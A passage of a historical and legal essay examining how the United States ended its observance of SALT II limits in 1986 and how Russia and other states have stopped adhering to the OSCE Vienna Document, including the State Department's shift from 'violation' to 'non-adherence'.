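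The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* show that Reagan's advisers were divided when they met on June 3. Secretary of State George Shultz thought it would be "a great error" to give up the sense of constraint. Weinberger wanted the United States to consider itself free once the treaty's term ended in December. Attorney General Edwin Meese reasoned that the agreements were not legally binding, so the issue was "how to get into the best propaganda position". Reagan asked how to answer the fact that the Soviets had dismantled 755 weapons systems and the United States only 294. General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that the Soviets had been scrapping much older missiles without MIRVs.

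A week later, in *National Security Decision Directive 173*, Reagan decided to go "the extra mile" and continue his no-undercut policy, although he found that the Soviet Union was not exercising the equal restraint on which the policy depended. The Navy would dismantle one Poseidon submarine, the *Sam Rayburn*, and the Soviet Union would get more time to correct violations that were still reversible. Reagan considered the testing and deployment of the SS-25 irreversible and reserved the right to respond, perhaps with the small Midgetman missile. American responses did not have to copy the Soviet violation, but they should deny the Soviets its benefits.

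Reagan also said future decisions would depend on whether the Soviets corrected their violations, reversed their military buildup, and negotiated seriously in Geneva. Only the first condition concerned the promise he accused them of breaking. The treaty allowed a large buildup below its ceilings, and a government can refuse another's negotiating proposals without breaching an existing commitment. The United States was entitled to attach new conditions to restraint it had no obligation to show, but even perfect Soviet compliance with the treaty might not have satisfied them. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Soviet government accused Washington of "crawling" out of the treaty.

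### May 1986: the decision to stop

The eighth Trident submarine, the *Nevada*, raised the same problem in the spring of 1986, this time over two Poseidon submarines. Fifty-two senators, including 14 Republicans, asked Reagan to stay within the limits, according to *Nuclear weapons*, by Norris, Cochran and colleagues. *Memorandum From William Wright, Robert Linhard, and Sven Kraemer*, a set of talking points by White House staff, reports that another 34 supported a military response to the violations. It also reports that Margaret Thatcher called the existing policy "an important act of statesmanship" and advised Reagan to continue it.

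The same talking points compare the SALT agreements to a contract that each side should keep only while it remains in its "net best interests". This is a fair description of how the administration had come to see its political commitment, although a contract is supposed to bind even parties that would rather leave.

The State Department wanted to scrap both Poseidon submarines, and the Pentagon wanted to keep them. John Poindexter proposed a compromise on April 18 in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)*. The United States would scrap the submarines, which the Navy had long planned to retire, but announce that it was ready to exceed the next limit in November.

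On May 27, Reagan went further. In a statement reproduced by the Reagan Library (1986), he announced that the United States would base its forces on the Soviet threat and not on "standards contained in the SALT structure". It would remain "technically in observance" until it equipped its 131st B-52 bomber with cruise missiles near the end of the year. If the Soviets used the time constructively, he promised to take that into account. A secret version, the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 227*, also directed the Pentagon to preserve options for encrypting American telemetry, a practice he was accusing the Soviet Union of.

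The expired SALT I Interim Agreement was almost an afterthought. The secret directive rejected only the standards of "a flawed treaty", meaning SALT II, and White House staff were unsure what would happen to SALT I. *Memorandum From Robert Linhard and Sven Kraemer* contains two draft answers, one that dropped both agreements and one that kept SALT I. Linhard and Kraemer recommended the first because they thought Reagan would not want to perpetuate SALT I's "inequities", notably the larger number of launchers it allowed the Soviets. Reagan agreed the same day.

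Linhard and Kraemer saw no legal obstacle. They reported that Vance and his Soviet counterpart, Andrei Gromyko, had worded their 1977 promises on SALT I differently so that nobody could mistake them for a binding agreement.

### The July session and the new promise

According to an announcement published by the Reagan Library (1986), the Soviet government asked for a special session of the Standing Consultative Commission, and the United States agreed to answer its questions about the May decision. The delegations met in Geneva in late July. In August, Poindexter told Reagan that the Soviets had rejected the president's proposal for a new framework of mutual restraint and maintained that they were in full compliance.

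They also called unfair a promise that Reagan had made in May. Assuming no significant change in the threat, he had said, the United States would deploy no more strategic delivery vehicles, and no more warheads on strategic ballistic missiles, than the Soviet Union did. (The secret directive contained the same promise without the escape clause about the threat.)

Poindexter did not record the Soviet reasoning, but the relative size of the two forces may explain some of it. According to tables that Norris and colleagues compiled for the start of 1987, the Soviet Union had about 2,500 delivery vehicles and the United States nearly 2,000. The Federation of American Scientists notes that SALT also counted several hundred B-52s in storage, so the American figure is somewhat low by SALT standards. The same tables imply about 7,800 American ballistic missile warheads, while Reagan put the Soviet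 total at over 9,000. The United States could therefore add hundreds of delivery vehicles and more than a thousand warheads without breaking its pledge.

The promise also omitted the bombs and cruise missiles carried by bombers. The United States had about 5,300 of these weapons and the Soviet Union at most 1,200. Converting an existing B-52 to carry cruise missiles added no delivery vehicle and no ballistic missile warhead, so the promise did not limit the conversion program that was about to break the earlier commitment to observe SALT II.

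### The limit and the 131st bomber

SALT II's limit of 1,320 covered launchers for missiles with MIRVs and bombers with long-range cruise missiles. Because no more than 1,200 of these could be missile launchers, a side that used its full allowance of launchers had room for 120 such bombers. The United States was slightly under the launcher limit and had room for 130, as the figures in Norris and colleagues show:

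| US weapons, late 1986 | Number |
|---|---|
| ICBMs with MIRVs (540 Minuteman III, 10 MX) | 550 |
| Submarine missiles with MIRVs (256 Poseidon, 384 Trident) | 640 |
| **Missile launchers (limit 1,200)** | **1,190** |
| B-52s with cruise missiles | 130 |
| **Total (limit 1,320)** | **1,320** |

The 131st bomber brought the total to 1,321. The table also shows why the Navy had to scrap two Poseidon submarines to make room for the *Nevada*. With both still in service, the United States would have had 1,222 missile launchers. Scrapping only one, with its 16 launchers, would have left 1,206, six over the limit.

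Under Article VI, a converted bomber counted toward the limit from the time it left the conversion shop. Poindexter applied this rule in a memo to Reagan before arms talks resumed in September, writing that the United States would pass the limit when the bomber rolled out of the plant. He advised waiting until near the end of the year, after the congressional elections and the next round of talks. Workers pushed the bomber out of a hangar at Kelly Air Force Base in Texas on November 12, so by the treaty's rule the United States was already over the limit when Reagan's advisers met for a final review on November 25.

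The White House counted from a later date. Alton Keel, the acting national security adviser, told Reagan in a memo drafted for Poindexter's signature that the choice of date was "somewhat arbitrary", and recommended one that would avoid the NATO ministers' December meetings. The Pentagon considered the bomber deployed when it landed at Carswell Air Force Base on November 28. The bomber had fittings for 12 cruise missiles but carried none, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52*.

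### What leaving a treaty in force would have required

Reagan needed no legal procedure to end US observance of SALT II. The treaty was unratified, and its term would in any case have ended on December 31, 1985. He had made his promise to observe it by public statement and could withdraw it the same way.

If the treaty had been in force, Reagan would have had two main ways out. Article XIX allowed a party to withdraw if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests, but the party had to explain those events and give six months' notice. The United States could also have suspended the treaty over a material Soviet breach. Under the Vienna Convention's procedure, it would have had to notify the Soviet Union in writing, normally wait at least three months, and seek a peaceful settlement if the Soviets objected. Neither option would have let the United States exceed the limit on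 the day it announced its decision.

Reagan gave about the six months' notice that Article XIX would have required had the treaty been in force, although he was free to give none. The bomber reached Carswell six months and a day after his announcement, but it had left the hangar two weeks before the six months were up.

At the November meeting, Kenneth Adelman, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, advised against speaking of "violating SALT II", according to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*. He said that the United States had made a political commitment which the Soviets would not match, and was now "moving past" it. His wording was self-serving but sound, because Reagan's promise had always depended on equal Soviet restraint and he had openly withdrawn it before exceeding the limit. If the Soviets had complied fully, as they claimed,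 the condition would have been met, but Reagan could still have withdrawn the promise and accepted the political damage.

### A double standard, or a useful limit

The administration's main argument was that the United States could not accept a "double standard", under which it kept every provision while the Soviets chose which to obey. This argument is stronger for the rules on new missiles and encryption, where the administration had found continuing violations, than for the numerical limits. In April 1986 Poindexter told Reagan privately that the Soviets were still dismantling missiles with MIRVs to make room for new ones, as SALT required, and exceeded only one numerical limit, the one on total delivery vehicles.

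Critics thought this continuing Soviet restraint was worth more than a protest against the violations. Eugene Carroll, a retired admiral, wrote in the Christian Science Monitor's *The 131st bomber won't be the most popular aircraft* that in seven years the Soviets had deactivated 12 missile submarines, 45 bombers and 450 ballistic missiles to stay within SALT ceilings. Senator Sam Nunn, who usually supported the Pentagon, warned that the Soviets could expand faster because they already had missiles in production. Britain, West Germany, Canada and the Netherlands publicly deplored the bomber's deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact*. All the other NATO members had urged Reagan to reconsider.

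The House of Representatives voted 256 to 145 in June for a non-binding resolution supporting the limits. In August it voted 225 to 186 to cut off money for weapons that would exceed them. The Senate would agree only to a non-binding appeal, which replaced the House's ban in the final defense bill. In a Washington Post and ABC News poll that Norris and colleagues cite, 61 percent of respondents wanted to abide by SALT II until there was a new agreement, and 29 percent supported Reagan's decision.

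Much of this debate depended on what the Soviets would build without the limits. At the June 1985 meeting, CIA Director William Casey said they could have 12,000 warheads by 1990 and that continued restraint would do little to stop them. Weinberger thought they could add 7,000 warheads without exceeding the limits. Reagan sent Congress a classified set of projections on June 19, 1986, and an unclassified version in August. He wrote in the August cover letter, *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report*, that without SALT II the Soviets "would not necessarily expand their forces significantly" beyond the growth already projected with it. He argued that they already had more than enough weapons to meet reasonable military needs.

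Senator Dale Bumpers used CIA figures to argue the opposite, that the Soviets would have several thousand more warheads by the mid-1990s without SALT than with it. Both forecasts could be right if the CIA was estimating what the Soviets could build and Reagan was estimating what they would choose to build, though Bumpers did not describe the CIA's figure that way.

Supporters of the administration also argued that the limits would soon constrain the United States more than the Soviet Union. In the Heritage Foundation paper *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance*, Holmes (1985) estimated that by 1991 the United States would have to dismantle missiles carrying 1,320 to 2,240 warheads, and the Soviets about 558 missiles, only 112 of them with MIRVs. The comparison exaggerates the gap because it counts American warheads but Soviet missiles. If the 112 missiles carried between four and ten warheads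 each and the rest carried one, the Soviet loss would have been roughly 900 to 1,600 warheads.

Both sides could find support in what the Soviets had built. The Soviets had 704 launchers for missiles with MIRVs in November 1978, by the agreed data that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, and about 1,154 by the start of 1987, according to the tables in Norris and colleagues. SALT II had plainly allowed a large buildup, as Reagan complained. But 818 of the 1987 launchers were for ICBMs, just two below the limit for that category, which strongly suggests that the limit restrained the Soviets.

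### After the limit

The Los Angeles Times reported that Gorbachev called the American step a "major mistake" and said it showed "contempt" for arms control. The Soviet government declared on December 5 that it had every reason to consider itself free of its own commitment, but would keep to the treaty "for the time being". It had roughly 1,194 weapons that counted toward the limit of 1,320, including about 40 bombers carrying cruise missiles, and could have added more than a hundred before reaching it.

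In July 1990 the Soviet Union still had slightly fewer delivery vehicles than in 1979, so the total does not show the rapid expansion that critics feared. This fits Reagan's forecast better than the critics', but it does not show that the limits had been useless, because the Soviets had promised to keep to them for a time and arms negotiations continued. A count of launchers and bombers also does not measure growth in warheads.

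The American pledge also disappeared from the compliance reports. In February 1987, Reagan (1987) told Congress that the SALT agreements were "now behind us" and that the year's report on arms control would not discuss Soviet compliance with them. He added that the United States was keeping all its "current treaty obligations and political commitments", which was consistent because he no longer counted SALT II among them.

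Reagan's separate report on Soviet noncompliance, sent in March, summarized four SALT II violations in its introduction but left them out of the detailed findings. The administration dropped them from the findings because the United States had abandoned its SALT II commitment, not because that commitment was political. The report kept the Helsinki finding about Zapad-81, although the Final Act was no more legally binding than the SALT II commitment. The administration said the Soviet conduct was as serious as before, but once the United States had stopped observing SALT II itself, it had little basis for demanding that the Soviets correct their behavior.

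### Cause or justification

In his March 1987 report, Reagan called the continuing pattern of Soviet noncompliance the "primary reason" for his decision to stop observing the SALT II limits. Some of the evidence supports him. His administration had complained about Soviet violations for years before he acted, and even Shultz, who opposed breaking the limits in April 1986, wanted some response to them. The violations also gave Reagan a way to end his promise without appearing to break it.

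The timing points to another cause. In April 1986 Poindexter reported that Admiral William Crowe, Vessey's successor, judged the limits to have only a marginal effect on either side's military capability. Observing them in May was easy because two worn-out submarines were due for retirement. No such submarine would be available in November, and Poindexter expected the "economic and military rationales" for exceeding the limits to be much better then. The United States stopped when observing the limits would have meant giving up weapons it wanted to keep, and no new Soviet violation determined the date.

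Officials also did not expect the Soviets to use their last chance to comply. In *Memorandum From the Vice President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Gregg)*, Gregg and Watson told Vice President George Bush in April that it would be "very difficult, if not impossible" for the Soviets to return to compliance. They called exceeding the 1,320 limit "a foregone conclusion". The Soviets had already deployed the SS-25, a violation the administration had classed as irreversible.

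The discussion on November 25 is the strongest evidence. Two more Poseidon submarines, identical to the pair Reagan had scrapped in May, were due for overhaul. Retiring them would have saved about $150 million and eventually made room for another 32 bombers, although Weinberger said the Navy could not dismantle them for a year. Crowe reported that the Navy and Air Force wanted to go ahead with the overhauls and the bombers, and that both had examined the question "with no SALT in mind". When Shultz said they would have to explain why these submarines differed from the ones in May, Crowe replied, "That isn't easy to explain." Reagan said he had never liked SALT.

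Representative Les Aspin said instead that Reagan was trying to appease conservatives angry about his secret arms sales to Iran. That may have made Reagan less willing to reverse the decision at the last minute, but he had announced it in May, months before the sales became public.

Soviet violations were therefore a real grievance, but they served mainly to justify ending observance. Without them, Reagan would probably still have refused to scrap useful weapons to comply with an expired treaty he disliked, though he might have waited longer and would have faced more resistance from Congress and the allies. His response to the Krasnoyarsk radar supports this reading. He considered the radar a clear violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty but did not withdraw from that treaty, which was in force and required six months' notice.

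## 1990 to 2026: the Vienna Document and the change from violation to non-adherence

The United States stopped observing SALT II in 1986, but the political commitments on military exercises continued after the Soviet Union dissolved. In 1990 the states of the CSCE, renamed the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) in 1995, adopted the first Vienna Document, which built on the Helsinki and Stockholm measures, according to the OSCE. The current edition, the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011*, took effect on December 1, 2011, and it still describes its commitments as "politically binding". Its 57 participating states include the United States, Russia and the Central Asian republics. The US government reports every year on which states are failing to keep these commitments, though it no longer calls such a failure a violation.

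### What the participating states promise

By December 15 each year, every state is to send the others data on the military forces it will have on January 1 in the zone where the document applies. The zone covers all of Europe, with the adjoining seas and airspace, and Central Asia. States also exchange information on their defense policy, force planning and military budgets. They send a calendar of the coming year's large exercises or a statement that they plan none.

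A state must give at least 42 days' notice of an exercise or other concentration of land forces that involves at least 9,000 troops, 500 armored combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces, or that reaches a separate threshold for tanks. If at least 13,000 troops take part, the host must also invite observers from every participating state. Both troop thresholds are lower than the Stockholm Document's. As before, a state does not have to give notice of a "snap" exercise, one that commanders call without warning their troops, until it begins. Under a 2012 decision, a state whose exercises all fall below the notification thresholds must still announce at least one major exercise a year.

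States can check one another by inspecting an area, within a quota, to see what military activity is under way, and by visiting units to compare them with the declared data.

In paragraph 16, states promise to "consult and cooperate with each other" about unusual, unscheduled and militarily significant activities outside normal peacetime locations. A state alarmed by such activity first asks for an explanation. If it isn't satisfied with the answer, it can call a meeting with the other state, and then a joint session of the OSCE's two standing bodies in Vienna, the Permanent Council and the Forum for Security Co-operation. The state under suspicion may also invite foreign visitors to see for themselves.

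None of these bodies can rule that a state has broken its promise. The forum decides by consensus, so the accused state would have to agree to the ruling. Governments instead make statements, which the forum attaches to its journal, and meet yearly to assess implementation. In June 2026 the OSCE secretariat described the measures as "not goodwill gestures" but agreed commitments with "compliance mechanisms attached to them". Those mechanisms, the inspections and consultations, can establish what a state is doing or that it refuses to explain itself. Each government then decides for itself whether the state has broken its promise.

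OSCE's *Special Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation* (2021) records a typical dispute, from the forum's meeting of October 20, 2021. For the second time in five years, Russia had refused to let the forum reissue the Vienna Document with the decisions states had adopted since 2011. Britain accused Russia of reneging on its "obligations", while the United States spoke of "politically-binding commitments". Russia replied that the paragraph on reissuing the document includes the words "as appropriate", which made it "a recommendation, rather than an obligation".

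Russia had the stronger case in this dispute. The states were meeting as they had promised, and that promise did not require them to agree. The complaints made at the same session about Russian exercises were more serious.

### Exercises below the thresholds

Russia had just held Zapad-2021, a successor to the exercise behind the 1981 finding. It told the forum that, by the Vienna Document's counting rules, at most 6,400 troops would serve under any one command. Senior Russian officials had publicly put the total at about 200,000. When the United States asked how Russia had arrived at the lower number, Russian diplomats told it to read the Vienna Document.

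Both figures could have been accurate. The Vienna Document requires notice only of individual activities conducted under one operational command by land forces, with or without air or naval support (Rosa-Hernández, 2023, *How Russia’s retreat from the Vienna Document information exchange undermines European security*). NATO members had long complained that Russia divided large exercises into smaller ones and labeled some of them snap exercises. To keep each exercise below the threshold of 9,000 troops, Russia would have had to divide 200,000 troops among at least 23 separately commanded exercises. It could have needed fewer, since the public figure presumably included sailors, aircrews, and troops east of the Urals, outside the zone the document covers.

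Whether Russia broke its commitment therefore depends on who commanded the various parts, which it refused to disclose. If one headquarters directed enough of them, Russia had to notify the other states. If the commands were really separate, Russia used a loophole, and the remedy was to change the rule. The Soviet notice of 1981 visibly left out the troop number, whereas in 2021 Russia supplied one that nobody outside could check. The American delegation complained of "false and confusing narratives" but did not call the figure a breach.

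Thirty-four states had proposed amending the Vienna Document in October 2019 to lower its thresholds, require more information on snap exercises and add inspections when a state invoked paragraph 16. Russia said it could envisage updating the document only if NATO gave up its policy of "containment".

Russia's annual data had gaps that are easier to judge. Russia left out its forces in Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions of Georgia that it occupies. Its data for 2022 also omitted two types of combat aircraft, one type of attack helicopter and the BRM-1K armored vehicle, according to the U.S. State Department (2023). Russia regards the two regions as independent countries, but that does not excuse leaving out its forces there, because the document commits each state to report its own forces anywhere in the zone.

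Ukraine had also used the document's procedures for reducing risk. In 2014 it asked unarmed OSCE personnel to come and dispel concerns about military activity, but they could not get into Crimea. In the spring of 2021 it asked Russia to explain a military build-up near the border. Russia gave no substantive answer and insisted it did not have to give one, though it accepted a Swiss inspection in the Voronezh and Belgorod regions.

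### The requests of February 2022

The State Department's April 2023 report describes events before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On January 10, 2022, Latvia announced that it would inspect an area starting at Bryansk, near the point where Russia, Belarus and Ukraine meet. Russia accepted the next day but cancelled on January 21, citing COVID-19. On February 3 Belarus gave the same reason for refusing a Latvian inspection. Five days later Belarus announced that a joint exercise with Russia, Union Resolve, would begin on February 10, and it invited observers only from Latvia and Lithuania.

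On February 9, Lithuania invoked paragraph 16 on behalf of itself, Latvia and Estonia. Belarus answered that Union Resolve was exempt from advance notice because it was a snap exercise, and that it was below the thresholds in any case. At a meeting on February 14, the Belarusian delegation avoided giving clear answers, and Russia did not attend.

Ukraine had sent Russia its own request on February 11. Russia replied that it was not conducting any significant military activity that it had to report. It declined to meet Ukraine and made counter-accusations. On February 18 it refused to attend a joint session of the two OSCE bodies, and six days later it invaded Ukraine.

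The State Department found that both Russia and Belarus had failed to give notice of the forces, to invite observers properly and to consult in good faith. It based its estimates on a count of Russian battalion tactical groups, assuming that each had about 750 soldiers, 30 armored combat vehicles and 18 artillery pieces. Applying those assumptions to the three main concentrations gives these totals:

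| Concentration just before the invasion | Battalion groups | Troops | Armored vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Belarus | 19 | 14,250 | 570 | 342 |
| Near Belgorod, Russia | 22 | 16,500 | 660 | 396 |
| Crimea | 18 | 13,500 | 540 | 324 |
| *Threshold for notice* | | *9,000* | *500* | *250* |
| *Threshold for observers* | | *13,000* | *500* | *250* |

These estimates are based on nominal unit sizes, but the margin is large. The troops near Belgorod would have numbered fewer than 9,000 only if the average group had been at about 55 percent of its normal strength. In Belarus the figure is 63 percent, even without counting Belarus's own soldiers. The State Department concluded that all three concentrations had "almost certainly" reached at least one threshold for notice.

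It accused Russia of failing to invite observers to the concentration near Belgorod but not to the one in Crimea, although its estimate for Crimea was also above 13,000 troops. The host state must invite the observers, so making the same charge about Crimea would have implied that Crimea was Russian. That is probably why the charge is missing.

Belarus claimed to be holding a snap exercise, which would have excused the late notice. But the forces had been gathering since January, and the State Department found no evidence that the exercise came without warning to the troops. In its reply, Russia seemed to assume that paragraph 16 applies only to activities above the notice thresholds. The paragraph contains no such limit, so Russia owed Ukraine an explanation even if its account of the numbers had been right.

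The Berlin research institute SWP (2025) points out that none of the OSCE's rules in this field were designed to prevent a war of aggression. But the requests did put each refusal on record with the other governments before the war began. Rosa-Hernández argues that the Vienna Document made it easier for Ukraine and NATO countries to call out the build-up publicly. A state with nothing to hide loses little by explaining an exercise, so a refusal is some evidence of bad intent. It is weak evidence on its own, because Russia had refused in much the same way in spring 2021 and did not launch its invasion that year.

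### Russia's refusal to send data

Russia last submitted its annual data on December 15, 2021. On January 16, 2023, a month after the next submission was due, the head of its arms control delegation in Vienna, Konstantin Gavrilov, told the forum's chair that Russia would not submit data for 2023, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023).

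Gavrilov gave two reasons, which Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kremlin refuses to disclose military data to OSCE members* (2023) also reports. The Czech Republic had suspended its Vienna Document commitments toward Russia, and Ukraine had declared that it would not take part in the 2023 exchange or send some routine notices. Any data Russia gave to other states, he wrote, would "for sure end up in the hands of" those two countries.

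He also accused 29 states of failing to send some notices on time, and the Netherlands of removing Russia from its list of recipients, according to Rosa Hernández's *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (2023). The State Department replied that the United States was still keeping all its commitments under the document and sending the required information to every participating state, including Russia. In January 2024 Russia sent a similar letter, this time citing several states that had suspended their commitments toward it.

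Russia's claim that others suspended first is at best true only of the annual data. A year before Gavrilov's letter, Russia had stopped accepting inspections, massed forces without giving notice and refused to consult. The states that suspended their commitments toward Russia said they were responding to the invasion that followed.

### Is reciprocal suspension a breach?

If the Vienna Document were a treaty, the law would provide a test. Russia was also failing to comply with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. The United States responded with what it called "lawful countermeasures". It withheld notices, data and inspections under that treaty from Russia but continued to meet its obligations to all the other parties.

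A state needs no such legal justification to suspend a political commitment, so whether the Czech Republic failed to keep its commitment when it withheld data from Russia depends on what the states promised. If each promised its data unconditionally, the Czech Republic failed to keep its commitment, whatever the provocation. If each promised its data in return for the others' data, a state can withhold data from one that fails to provide its own and still keep its commitment. Reagan's no-undercut policy stated its condition openly. The American reports cite no similar condition in the Vienna Document, and say only that states "will exchange" the information.

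The reciprocal reading is still better, because these measures are meant to create mutual openness, which one side cannot achieve alone. Under the unconditional reading, Ukraine would have to describe its forces each December to the army attacking it. But if any lapse released all the other states from their commitments, one late notice could end the whole exchange.

States could sensibly borrow the limits that international law places on countermeasures, as Schachter thought they might borrow other treaty rules. A suspending state would name the breach it was answering, withhold cooperation only from the state responsible, keep its response proportionate and resume cooperating when that state did. By that standard, the Czech suspension is defensible because it answered a very serious breach and applied only to Russia. Russia's suspension fails the standard because Russia withheld data from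 all 56 other states, at least 50 of which had submitted theirs by February 2023. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) stresses that Russia sent nothing even to states that had sent it their own data.

Gavrilov's prediction that the data would leak is his strongest point, because Russia could hardly expect Poland, for example, to keep Russian data from Ukraine. But Rosa-Hernández observes that Belarus could also pass other states' information to Russia. If the Czech Republic was still sending its data to Belarus, the Czech suspension deprived Russia of very little and was a poor reason for Russia to withhold data from everyone.

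The American reports do not address whether reciprocal suspension is permissible. The 2025 edition has no finding against the Czech Republic or any other state that suspended its commitments toward Russia. It also does not address Ukraine's compliance, and that omission is harder to assess. In February 2023 an unnamed official from a participating state listed Ukraine and Armenia among four states whose data was "on delay". Armenia had by then described its data that way for years without sending any, and the State Department found that it was not adhering to its commitments, although Armenia cited its conflict with Azerbaijan. The department has not said publicly whether Ukraine later sent its data or whether the war excused a failure to send it.

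Russia never announced that it was leaving the Vienna Document. In August 2022 its defense minister, Sergei Shoigu, said the document "remains formally in force" but had no prospect of practical implementation. In March 2023 the Russian delegation reportedly said it was not renouncing the commitment and would be guided by what other states did. Russia could have withdrawn without breaking the law. By staying, it can receive data from states that still send it and complain about those that don't, but it also remains answerable for its own failures to comply.

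### Neglect and defiance

In its 2025 report, the State Department found that four states "did not adhere" to the Vienna Document in 2024. It used almost the same words for all four, though the cases have little in common.

| State | Last annual data sent | Reason given | US response, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uzbekistan | February 2003 | None reported | Talks in Tashkent and Washington, offer of technical help |
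| Kyrgyz Republic | Data for January 2014 | None reported | Talks in Bishkek, offer of help |
| Armenia | December 2019 | Conflict with Azerbaijan | Diplomatic outreach |
| Russia | December 2021 | Other states' suspensions | Condemnation at the OSCE, demand that it end the invasion |

Uzbekistan has been silent the longest and Russia the shortest, so the length of a lapse is a poor guide to its seriousness. Uzbekistan and the Kyrgyz Republic have neglected their commitments. Neither seems to have denied that the data is due or to have withheld it to gain an advantage over a neighbor. The Kyrgyz Republic is not even connected to the OSCE's communications network, which states use to send their notices. Both states had exercises to report. In 2024 Uzbekistan hosted a two-week exercise with Indian forces and the Kyrgyz Republic hosted several with its allies, but neither gave notice.

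American officials have treated these two cases mainly as capacity problems. In 2022 they offered Uzbekistan a working group of experts to remove technical obstacles and proposed a plan with milestones. Neither country had sent its data by the end of 2024. Turkmenistan, which had also failed to keep its commitments, began to improve in 2023. It submitted its annual reports for 2024 and accepted every inspection.

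Armenia's case falls between neglect and defiance. Every year it gives notice that its data will be delayed, which acknowledges that the data is due, but a delay that has lasted since 2020 with no end date amounts to a refusal. Armenia acted deliberately, and a country at war with its neighbor has an obvious motive for secrecy. In July 2020 it also said it could not accept Turkish inspectors. The State Department reported that Armenia did not seem to intend to return fully in 2025 but might agree to activities with particular partners.

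Russia compiled its data until 2021, so it has the staff and equipment to do so. It refused as a matter of policy and defended the refusal in writing. Technical assistance would therefore not help. The State Department wrote that Russia's first step back must be to end its invasion and occupation of Ukrainian territory. That is far more than the Vienna Document's reporting rules require, although the document also recalls the Helsinki commitment not to use force.

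Belarus is a fourth kind of case. The State Department found no new problems there in 2024 but still listed the failures of 2022 as unresolved. Belarus cannot now give notice of forces that crossed into Ukraine years ago, but it could still admit that it should have given notice.

### The document's present state

The State Department's April 2025 report, apparently the latest published, covers conduct only through 2024. Zagorski (December 2024) wrote that the Vienna Document was "not operational amid the war in Ukraine". In June 2026 the OSCE secretariat called the document "a valuable instrument in preventing further escalation".

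Zagorski's description fits relations with Russia. No state tried to inspect Russia under the Vienna Document in 2024, and Russia, Poland, Armenia and Tajikistan all officially maintained pauses dating from the pandemic. Elsewhere the document still worked to some extent. Tajikistan admitted inspectors despite its official pause, and Poland voluntarily hosted observers at a military activity. The document has therefore remained in use mostly among states that need it less, though it could be useful again if the war ends. Graef (2025) recommends that the OSCE support the monitoring of a ceasefire and reconsider the rules on notice and observation in light of drones and long-range precision weapons, which can threaten a neighbor without a large concentration of troops.

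Russia formally withdrew from the CFE Treaty on November 7, 2023, and NATO members suspended it the same day. Russia stopped carrying out the Vienna Document without leaving it, so there is no comparable date for that agreement's breakdown.

### From "violation" to "non-adherence"

In 1984 the Reagan administration wrote that the Soviet Union had "violated its political commitment" on exercise notices. The State Department would not use that phrase today. Its 2025 report reserves "violation" and "compliance" for legally binding agreements and uses "adherence" for political commitments. The report describes North Korea as "not adhering" to three political agreements on its nuclear program, including the 2018 Singapore statement, and "in violation" of its legal obligations on nuclear inspections.

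The distinction developed slowly:

- By 2005 the annual report's title already paired "adherence to" with "compliance with".
- In 2019 "adherence" could still refer to legal duties. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes a description of that year's report as an assessment of states' "adherence" to "obligations".
- In June 2020 the U.S. State Department (2020) wrote that a state which breaks a political commitment is "not adhering" to it "rather than 'violating'" it. The department said it followed this rule "in general", and it kept that qualification in 2023.
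- In April 2024 the U.S. State Department (2024) dropped the qualification and used "violation" and "compliance" only for legal obligations.
- The 2025 report also defines an "adherence concern", a suspicion of non-adherence on which the government has made no determination.

The department has not explained the change in these reports, but its definition of a violation suggests a reason. A violation "may give rise to international legal remedies". Calling a broken political commitment a violation would imply that the United States could seek such remedies, and that other states could seek them when the United States broke a commitment of its own. The United States has good reason to avoid that implication because it makes many political commitments without asking the Senate.

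Other governments and writers have not adopted the rule. Britain spoke of Russian "obligations" in 2021, and Rosa-Hernández wrote of Russian "noncompliance". American officials did not always use restrained language either. In June 2020, the month the State Department published its rule, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Ford wrote of "Russian cheating" in New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, which reviewed Moscow's record on "obligations and commitments" together.

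The new vocabulary does not seem to have lowered the standard of evidence. The department wrote in 2020 that it used "a similar process" to judge both kinds of promise, and in 2025 that it considered "similar factors". The findings on Russia and Belarus in 2022 are much better explained than the finding on Zapad-81. The 2023 report cites the relevant paragraphs, dates each exchange and gives the assumptions behind its troop estimates. The improvement comes from the report's format, which requires a description of the conduct and the analysis behind each finding. The format does not guarantee enough evidence, however, and the Federation of American Scientists titled its critique of the 2020 edition *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game, Despite Offering Little Evidence*.

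The department has also replaced the loose grades of the 1980s, such as "probable" and "likely", with two simpler categories, determinations and concerns, but it does not apply them consistently. The 2025 report lists the conduct behind each definite finding of non-adherence under the heading "Conduct Giving Rise to Adherence Concerns", although an adherence concern is supposed to mean that the government has not made a determination.

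It is harder to show that the change of wording affected the American response. In 2024 the United States imposed sanctions over Russia's chemical and biological weapons programs, which it considered treaty violations, but responded to Russia's failures under the Vienna Document mainly with statements. The greater seriousness of the weapons programs explains this at least as well as the difference in legal form. The United States also withheld military data from Russia under the CFE Treaty, which required a legal justification, but was still sending data under the Vienna Document in 2023, when it could have stopped without one. This is the opposite of what the difference in legal form would suggest. The United States probably wanted to preserve an exchange that most of Europe was still using.

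The clearest change is in how the State Department assesses the United States' own conduct. In 2020 it set out to assess American "compliance with and adherence to" arms control agreements and related commitments, including confidence-building measures. By 2023 it was assessing only American compliance with agreements, though it still judged other states on their political commitments as well.

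## 2015 to 2026: the Iran deal, New START's limits after expiry, and whether legal form affects compliance

The State Department now has separate words for breaking a legal obligation and breaking a political commitment, but governments sometimes link the two kinds of promise. In 2015 the UN Security Council attached binding sanctions to an unsigned nuclear deal with Iran. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, but Russia offered to keep observing its limits.

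### The Iran deal

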